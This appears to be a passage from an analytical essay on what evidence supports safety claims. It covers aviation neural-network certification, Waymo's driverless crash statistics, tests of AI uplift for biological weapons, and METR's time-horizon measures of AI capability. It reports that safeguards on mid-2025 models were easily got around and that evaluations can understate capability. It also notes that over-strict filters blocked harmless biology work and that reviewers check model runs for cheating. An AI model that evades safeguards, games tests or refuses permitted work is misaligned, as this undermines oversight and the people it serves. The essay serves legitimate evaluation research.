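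A draft standard from two industry bodies, SAE International and the European organisation EUROCAE, sets the same limit. Their slides on the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), which is titled with the standard's two names, say that the first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, up to level C. Developers cannot use the standard if the hazard assessment calls for a higher level. At the time, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October, the working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

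EASA's exclusion is an explicit limit on claims, much like the British nuclear regulator's limit of 10⁻⁴. Nobody has to pretend that a generalisation bound or a set of local proofs is enough for a level A system. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute the exclusion to limited operating experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques, and say that EASA will revisit it as the techniques improve. If a hazard assessment put a collision-avoidance network at level A or B, its developers could not certify it under the standard, however many properties they had proved.

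The limit is only as good as the hazard assessment, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed. Even below the limit, people may also mistake measured performance for safety. The committee's slides say that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". That would be true only if the thresholds were based on the hazard and the test data resembled real flights.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is concerned instead that the draft standard emphasizes the development process too much and evaluation of the finished model too little, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. The FAA wants evidence about the model, including its expected error and how much its output changes when the input does. It has already agreed with Collins on how to certify one neural network, which recommends a cruising altitude. Collins and the FAA treated it as a trial at level D, and the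 pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation.

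## Driverless cars and the number of miles needed

Driverless cars also rely on neural networks, but in the United States companies put them on public roads without waiting for an accepted way to certify them. The companies need to show that these cars kill and injure fewer people than the human drivers they replace. This can be checked by counting deaths and injuries if the cars drive far enough, unlike aviation's standard of one failure in a billion hours.

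In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used the formula for failure-free tests to calculate how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet at the time had 55 cars and had covered about 1.3 million miles in self-driving mode since 2009.

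| What the cars have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Their own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human rate (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that nobody could demonstrate the cars' safety by test-driving them before they went on sale, because the 11 billion miles would take their hypothetical fleet about 500 years.

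A bigger improvement takes fewer miles to detect, but the method behind the last row uses the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when deaths are few. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and others for using it. If the cars were 80% less deadly than human drivers, RAND's formula would give about 177 million miles. That is too few, because even a perfect record needs 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles, still far less than 11 billion.

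### What companies reported in the meantime

California required companies that tested self-driving cars to report each year how many miles they drove and how often the self-driving system disengaged, usually because the test driver took over. Journalists used these reports to rank the companies by miles per disengagement.

The ranking was a poor guide to safety because companies chose where to test. Suppose two companies have identical software. One tests on wide suburban streets and has a takeover every 10,000 miles, and the other tests in central San Francisco and has one every 1,000. The second company looks ten times worse, though it may be learning more. Companies also had to judge which takeovers to count, because the rules covered only those caused by a failure of the technology or needed for safety. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers could analyse an incident afterwards to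 determine whether the car would have crashed if the driver hadn't taken over. This is useful for engineering, but the company would still be judging its own performance. A company that wanted to report a lower takeover rate could also tell its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make testing more dangerous.

Once companies ran cars with nobody at the wheel, no test driver could take over, so the count lost most of its meaning. In 2025 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) proposed replacing it with reports of system failures that affect the driving.

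Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a mailing-list reply to the RAND report, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths because that would take only about a million miles. Seat belts and airbags would still stop most crashes from killing anyone, so fewer crashes should mean fewer deaths. This assumes that driverless cars have roughly the same mix of mild and severe crashes as human drivers.

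Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's project, had driven a million miles without a driver by early 2023, with two collisions of the kind that people normally report to the police. Waymo (2023) said that its results, together with simulations and other studies, underscored the system's ability to "reduce injuries and fatalities on the road". Human drivers would cause about 0.01 deaths in a million miles, so the driving provided no evidence about fatalities, and that part of the claim rested on the simulations.

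### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes its crash counts, mileage and comparison data for download. Some of the expected numbers below are calculated from the percentages and differences it reports.

| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
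|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. For the human figures, Waymo's researchers start with police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties. They leave out freeways and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary a lot within a city. They count every crash regardless of fault.

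People don't report all their crashes, so the researchers also raise the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. That share is a national estimate and may vary between cities. Without the correction, the reduction falls only from 82% to about 74%. The figure for serious crashes isn't corrected this way.

The choice of human baseline matters more. Waymo compares its cars with everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. That comparison is right if robotaxis replace average driving, but too lenient if they replace sober professional drivers. A comparison with taxi and ride-hailing drivers would need data on how far they travel and how often they crash, and Waymo says no such data are public. The age of human-driven cars doesn't explain much of the difference. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which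 Waymo describes on the same page, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than recent models. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

An outside study reached a similar conclusion from less data. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

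The results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where there were few crashes to count. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. The study is independent of Waymo's own analysis, but it used mileage that the company supplied voluntarily. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for them.

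So the injury result looks solid, but Waymo claims a little more in its publicity than on its data page. Waymo (2026) announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries, where 841 is the estimated number of injury crashes avoided. Each of those crashes would have hurt at least one person, but the estimate could be too high or too low, so it isn't a minimum. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its cars are more than 10 times safer than the average human driver. That fits the figures for serious crashes, but for injury crashes in general, the June figures give a factor of about 5.6.

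### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo's total is just under RAND's 275 million miles, but RAND's figure assumed no deaths. At least two people have died in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo. That September, in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then struck the motorcyclist. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes, but it reports three crashes with a serious injury or worse, so at most three were fatal.

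| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Observed rate per 100 million miles | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 1.11 | 2.86 |

Brookings gives the death rate for human driving in 2022 as 1.35 per 100 million miles and cites an estimate of about 0.5 for unimpaired drivers. With no fatal crashes, Waymo could have claimed a rate below the 2022 figure, though not quite below the 2013 one. With two, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about an eighth to twice the 2013 human rate. The comparison is rough because the national figures count deaths instead of crashes and include freeways and country roads.

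Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough for a significant result on deaths alone, so its best evidence is indirect. Its cars had three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. That difference is far too large to be chance, and most things that prevent serious injuries should prevent deaths too. About 1.6% of Waymo's injury crashes were serious, compared with 5.7% in the human benchmark. Bishop wrongly assumed that the share of serious crashes would be similar, which made the cars look worse than they were. A new type of failure at high speed could increase that share.

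### Closed lanes, police officers and school buses

The 82% applies to city streets. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, and by June 2026 it still had too few freeway miles for a comparison.

On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that three had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame and another had apparently tried to get around a line of highway patrol cars slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide.

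Waymo had already tried to fix this. After its cars entered construction zones in May, it paused freeway rides and recalled thousands of robotaxis. The rides returned gradually from late July (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The company's new recall documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

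None of the 11 led to a collision, so they would not appear in a crash count. Even if each had injured someone, adding 11 crashes to Waymo's 183 would only have lowered the reduction from 82% to 81%. A rare situation barely changes an average over hundreds of millions of miles, however badly the cars handle it. To measure this hazard, someone would have to count how often the cars encountered a closed lane and how often they drove into it. About 300 closures in a row without a mistake would support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, if future closures were similar.

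Waymo's two November recalls each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire fleet. One concerned closed lanes, and Waymo kept the cars off freeways while it worked on a permanent remedy. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo finished updating the software for that recall on 6 November.

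Software updates are another problem, because a new version starts with no miles driven. Federal investigators are examining whether an update in late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

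Waymo pools the miles driven by different software versions because splitting them would weaken the statistics. It could probably split them for injuries. Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so 800,000 miles without an injury crash would be enough to show that a new version was no worse than human drivers, and the fleet drives millions of miles a week. The same test would take about 14 million miles for serious injuries. It would take hundreds of millions for deaths, and the company will have changed the software again by then.

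Waymo decides whether a new version is safe enough to release with a safety case based on simulations and other tests, and treats its crash record as a later check. It has worked this way from the start. The company opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, more than two years before it reported its first million driverless miles. Waymo did eventually drive enough miles to test its safety claim, but only after the launch decision for which that evidence was needed.

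### When use can supply the evidence

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues for releasing the cars before they are perfect, since wider use would help them improve faster. The argument is strongest if the cars are already at least slightly safer than human drivers, which nobody could show in advance. Kalra and Paddock had suggested starting with pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

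Starting small worked for Waymo partly because the possible harm was limited enough to tolerate while the data accumulated. Even if its cars had been ten times as deadly as human drivers, we would expect only about 0.1 deaths in the first million miles. Each crash also hurts few people, and the company or a regulator can take the cars off the road within days, as happened with the freeways.

Injury crashes were also frequent enough to count. Human drivers would have had about four in that first million miles, so a large difference could show up early. Deaths are about 300 times rarer on these figures, and after 271 million miles there is still no direct answer on how driverless cars compare with human drivers.

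Finally, the harm was visible. A crash leaves damage, injured people, insurance claims and usually video, and federal rules require companies to report it. Visibility still depends on the rules, as the missing mileage data from Waymo's competitors shows. A car that drives through a construction site without hitting anyone may leave no record outside the company. The approach fails completely for a harm like a mass-casualty attack, because even one would be intolerable and its planners would try to hide.

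## Tests for help with biological weapons

Before releasing an AI model, developers have to judge whether it could help with a biological attack, because they can't build up a safety record through use as Waymo did. They need to be able to claim that the model does not materially help someone cause mass harm. A model that only repeats a textbook is little help to someone who already has the book, so the claim depends on "uplift", meaning how much better people do with the model than without it.

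Nobody can measure uplift in real attacks, so testers use five main types of measure instead. They are listed here in order, starting with the one furthest from the claim that needs support.

| Measure | What testers record | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Whether the model picks the right answer | A user, and any practical work |
| Troubleshooting tests | Whether the model can explain what went wrong in an experiment | A user who has to notice and describe the problem |
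| Expert red-teaming | How specialists who play the attacker rate the model's help | A comparison group without the model |
| Uplift trials on paper | How much better people answer questions with the model | Practical work |
| Uplift trials in a laboratory | How many more people complete practical tasks with the model | Obtaining equipment and materials, and joining the steps into one project |

The order is approximate. For example, red-teaming has no comparison group, but it can cover a whole plan, while a trial on paper covers only the questions someone has set.

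In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends reading safety tests as scientific experiments, asking what the testers measured and what claims that supports. Someone who can't name the capital of Laos may still pick Vientiane from a list with London, Paris and Rome. Similarly, a model that spots errors planted in a published laboratory protocol may not be able to help a user whose experiment has failed. Batalis doesn't think this makes the tests bad, since a well-designed test can still fail to support the broader claim someone bases on it.

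### The same generation of models on paper and in the laboratory

Two trials show how much the choice of measure matters. Both gave novices access to leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems that involved no laboratory work. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

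Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use language models with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off, and the other 76 had only the internet.

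| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell culture task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference on the core tasks was not significant. People with models were 0.79 times as likely to complete them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% is the true completion rate for novices without models, the rate with models could plausibly be from 1.6% to 17%. The trial is therefore compatible with models lowering the completion rate, having no effect on it or more than doubling it.

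The interval is so wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

Other results suggest that the models helped a little. The group with models did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They conclude that the uplift was probably modest and that an effect above 2.6 times is unlikely. But even a doubling could matter for mass-casualty risk, depending on how many people would try.

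The result also applies only to certain users. The participants had an equipped laboratory, an inventory of materials and four hours of training in using models, and they could not study the tasks outside the sessions. The trial didn't test trained biologists, teams or people who had a year to work on the tasks. It also didn't cover models from 2026, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as the worst case.

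### Why the laboratory result was so weak

One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that a chatbot can't easily put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, better models might not change much.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found another explanation in the participants' chat logs and notebooks. Before one of the practical tasks, participants made choices at a computer, and the original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which made practical skill look like the main problem. But many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of which were right. By their final attempt, just 29 were using a combination that could have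 worked, so the success rate among people with a workable plan was 41%.

The 29 may also have been the more capable participants, so others might not have reached 41% even with the right plan. Still, bad advice from the models seems to explain part of the result, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. A future trial could therefore find more uplift. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) also argues that inexperience is a poor defence, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

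### What the companies claimed in 2025

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic released these models before the results of either trial were published. Each company published test results alongside its models and stated whether the models had crossed its threshold for dangerous help.

OpenAI reported results from four biology tests of o3. It described one test as close to saturation, the point at which scores are too high to be informative. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but had not reached that threshold. It did not explain which result kept o3 below the threshold or what result would have put it above.

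There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's conclusion. All four tests measured knowledge or troubleshooting, which differ greatly from practical work, and OpenAI warned that the threshold was near. The laboratory trial later found no significant benefit from models of that generation, so OpenAI may well have been right. However, it could not have known that result at the time, and its published scores were evidence against its conclusion.

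Google DeepMind decided that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not dangerous because it did not "consistently or completely" help people through the key bottleneck stages. This criterion is sensible, since an attacker stuck at one stage can't continue. But DeepMind published results only from six multiple-choice sets, with no human scores, and mentioned open-ended red-teaming without giving the results. Readers can't tell from multiple-choice scores whether the model would get a person through a difficult stage, and without human scores they can't tell whether it was weaker than an expert.

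In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that one set of biology questions was saturated and that it no longer considered the set valid for ruling out danger. In its next report, on the Claude 4 models, it used the same set and said that the models scored below the threshold, without repeating its earlier warning. Anthropic had several other types of evidence, including red-teaming and uplift trials, so its decision may not have depended on these questions. But it did not make clear which tests it did depend on.

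Leaving out the caveat is the clearest drift of the three, because Anthropic had already identified the gap between the test and the claim. Anyone who compared OpenAI's scores with its conclusion could see the gap, although OpenAI did not argue for the step from one to the other. Companies may have good reasons to keep some details private, since an attacker could use a list of what a model can't do to work out where else to look for help. But an attacker seems less likely to benefit from knowing what score would have changed a company's mind.

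### The premises behind "not shown, so not dangerous"

Barnett and Thiergart write that safety cases based on tests often rely on two premises. One is that if a model doesn't show an ability in testing, it probably can't use that ability to cause harm. The other is that testers will see weaker "precursor" abilities before dangerous ones develop, which gives them time to act.

*Declare and Justify*, a companion paper by Barnett and Thiergart (2024), lists the assumptions behind a safety claim based on a model failing a test. One is that a model can't do the dangerous task unless it can do the test task.

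This condition is hard to meet when a person is involved. A model that fails a set of virology questions could still help an attacker who already knows virology and needs support only with planning or logistics.

The condition also explains why a high score is so hard to interpret. If an ability is necessary but not sufficient for causing harm, a model that lacks it is safe in that respect, but a model that has it may or may not be dangerous. When a test saturates, developers therefore lose a reason to believe the model is safe without gaining proof that it is dangerous, so "we cannot rule it out" accurately describes the evidence.

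Barnett and Thiergart think these assumptions could in principle be justified for misuse by people, though not with the tests available in 2024. Testers would have to be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. Testers have one advantage because they can access versions of a model without the usual safeguards.

The premise about precursors has held up fairly well in biology so far. Models matched experts on questions before anyone had shown a large effect in the laboratory, and companies had time to respond. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that this gap is not guaranteed. Precursor and dangerous abilities could appear in the same model, and testers might notice both too late.

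### From "ruled out" to "cannot rule out"

Anthropic changed its claim in May 2025. It said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for helping people with basic technical training to produce biological weapons, but its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 concluded that the company could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached that threshold. Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3. Its small uplift trials contributed to the decision. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift in Anthropic's trials as notable, but say that earlier trials of this kind had as few as 8 to 10 participants.

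In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a new version of its safety policy. *Section 2*, a summary of the report on Claude Mythos Preview, the first model Anthropic assessed under it, describes less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on judging the overall risk. By then the model's scores had saturated many of the tests. Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

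- CB-1: the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon
- CB-2: the model can stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new type of weapon.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) says the company "conservatively treated" earlier models as reaching the CB-1 threshold, and that it is hard to be fully confident whether any model does. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with images, it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic concludes only that the model "may cross" the threshold.

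Anthropic also plans to drop its test of whether a model can get past the screening that DNA suppliers use, because the company increasingly doubts that a good score means the designs would work. Anthropic stated this reason and still published the result, which is much better practice than quietly dropping the caveat about the saturated questions in 2025.

When Anthropic stopped saying that its models were below the threshold, it also added safeguards, which it later applied to more models. Releasing the models as before would have lowered its standard to suit its tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats that model as reaching CB-1, and Anthropic did the same for Claude Sonnet 5.5. This precaution means that Anthropic doesn't have to settle whether a model has crossed the threshold, which the available tests can't determine. It also leaves less reason to investigate,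 and Anthropic says that it may spend less time discussing the question once the matching safeguards are in place.

### Replacing a world-leading specialist

Anthropic still claims that neither Mythos 5.1 nor Opus 5.5 reaches the CB-2 threshold, although it holds this judgement about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

The two thresholds differ in how much help they require as well as in the type of weapon. Significant help is enough for CB-1, but for CB-2 the model must functionally replace a specialist. The claim that a model is below CB-2 therefore does not rule out material help, such as saving a team of experts a lot of time on a new weapon. Biology experts who red-teamed Mythos 5.1 gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, which means that it "saves expert meaningful time". Anthropic argues that scarce expertise is the main barrier to new weapons, so help that does not remove that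 barrier matters much less. This is plausible, but it depends on how many such experts a team would need and how much each could do with the time saved.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists a recent update to the threshold for novel weapons. Changing a threshold as models approach it can be a sign of drift, but it can also correct a definition that did not match the danger. A definition based on replacing experts at least suggests a direct test, comparing specialists with generalists who have the model.

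Anthropic ran something close to that test. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imagined crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the generalists largely overcame the gap in expertise.

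This result counts somewhat against the conclusion that the model can't replace specialists, but five teams are too few to show much, and the task was defensive. Anthropic gives more weight to weaknesses that came up throughout its testing. The model rarely had new ideas, went along with poorly framed questions, misreported some published findings and made overconfident plans. Users without the relevant expertise tended to miss its mistakes. These are good reasons to think the model falls short of a leading specialist, but they are judgements with no stated cut-off.

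The red-teamers mostly used an earlier version of the model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic suspects that some weaknesses were worse in that version than in the released one, so the tests may have understated the released model's capabilities. Anthropic says this modestly reduces its confidence.

The same difficulty came up with Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. In a similar exercise, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their results without the model, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model is below CB-2 but asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold. Unless that number is set, each model can improve modestly on the last and still pass. Mowshowitz doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

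More tests may not solve this. In an outside review of the decision on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR noted how heavily the decision depended on tests that need a lot of human work, and found no new automated test for CB-2 since May. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes some new kinds of test that OpenAI has tried. In one, the model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments, and in another, it runs a simulated laboratory. A model can't have memorised unpublished results, which removes one weakness of older question sets. But both tests measure research skill on a computer, so they give less direct evidence for the needed claim than the trial with 153 novices. OpenAI describes the prediction test as exploratory.

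### Relying on the safeguards

Once a company accepts that a model might help, its safety claim depends on stopping dangerous users from getting that help. Anthropic's protections include filters that check conversations as they happen, rewards for finding ways around them, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic describes the remaining catastrophic risk from known types of weapon as "low, but still not negligible". This is a control argument about the original harm, so the evidence for it has to be about the safeguards, not the model's score on a biology test.

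In Zhang and colleagues' trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the mid-2025 models despite their safeguards. This result doesn't show how well Anthropic's newer filters work, but it does show that safeguards can be ineffective.

Stricter filters also block legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they caught too many harmless requests, but kept blocking sensitive areas such as virology. Researchers with a good reason to do sensitive work can apply to use Mythos. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. The safety claim for approved Mythos users therefore depends more on checking who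 they are.

Safeguards can also change after a company has tested them. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models respond to 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Most results were steady between early October and early November, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. That change made the model more useful and doesn't show that it became less safe, but it does mean that the results of a safeguard test at launch may no longer hold a month later.

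## AI research and hacking ability after models outgrew the tests

When biology tests stopped separating safe models from dangerous ones, Anthropic treated its models as possibly dangerous and relied on safeguards. Models have also outgrown many of the tests for AI research and hacking ability.

A model that does AI research well could speed up the development of stronger models so much that people no longer have time to check them. A developer therefore needs to be able to claim that its model won't speed up research that much. It also needs to be able to claim that the model won't let attackers do serious damage by hacking that they couldn't have done without it. In 2025 companies supported both claims largely with inability arguments, reporting that a model had not done well enough on a set of research or hacking tasks.

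### How much the tester matters

In 2025 Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had already reported 0.51 for the same model on the same tasks. Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in Anthropic's tests, so the gap between the two testers' results for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Still, anyone who saw only the 0.21 would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

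Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only AI research test. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts at each task and got about 0.72. If a model succeeds on each attempt independently with probability *p*, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

| Success rate on one attempt | With 8 attempts | With 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
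| 1% | 8% | 39% |
| 5% | 34% | 92% |
| 15% | 73% | over 99.9% |

DeepMind's score may not have been a simple pass rate, but the table shows that eight attempts could produce a rise of that size with no change in the model.

Real attempts are not independent, because a model will fail some tasks however often it tries. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on each mixed task, its overall pass rate would rise from 50% with one attempt to about 67% with eight, while the formula, which assumes independent attempts, would predict a rise to 99.6%.

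Giving a model several attempts is the right way to measure its ability when the user can easily recognise a success. A hacker can see whether an attack has worked, and a researcher can measure whether a program runs faster. But in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models only one attempt at AI research tasks, although Anthropic had earlier planned to allow ten.

### How a time horizon works

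A decision-maker can learn little from a score of 0.51 about what a model could do in a real laboratory. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed a more intuitive unit, the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

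1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. The model attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% to near zero, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length.
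4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that *h* is four hours and *b* is 1.

| Human time for the task | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 2 hours | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
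| 8 hours | 33% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

This model's 80% horizon is only one hour. But if someone could run it ten times on each 16-hour task and keep the best result, it would complete up to 89% of the tasks, assuming the attempts are independent. So this "four-hour" model could be too unreliable for an employer but still dangerous when used by an attacker who can keep retrying.

A four-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the model works alone. The model usually finishes much faster. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so an experienced employee might do a "four-hour" task in much less time.

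The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

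### Running out of long tasks

To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and METR had fewer of these as models improved. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, partly because METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long those tasks would take a person.

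Small decisions in the analysis also began to matter more. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than any single horizon.

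When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. This was good practice, because METR kept publishing its measurements but told readers where they stopped being informative.

METR then added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that time horizons doubled every four months on METR's earlier chart.

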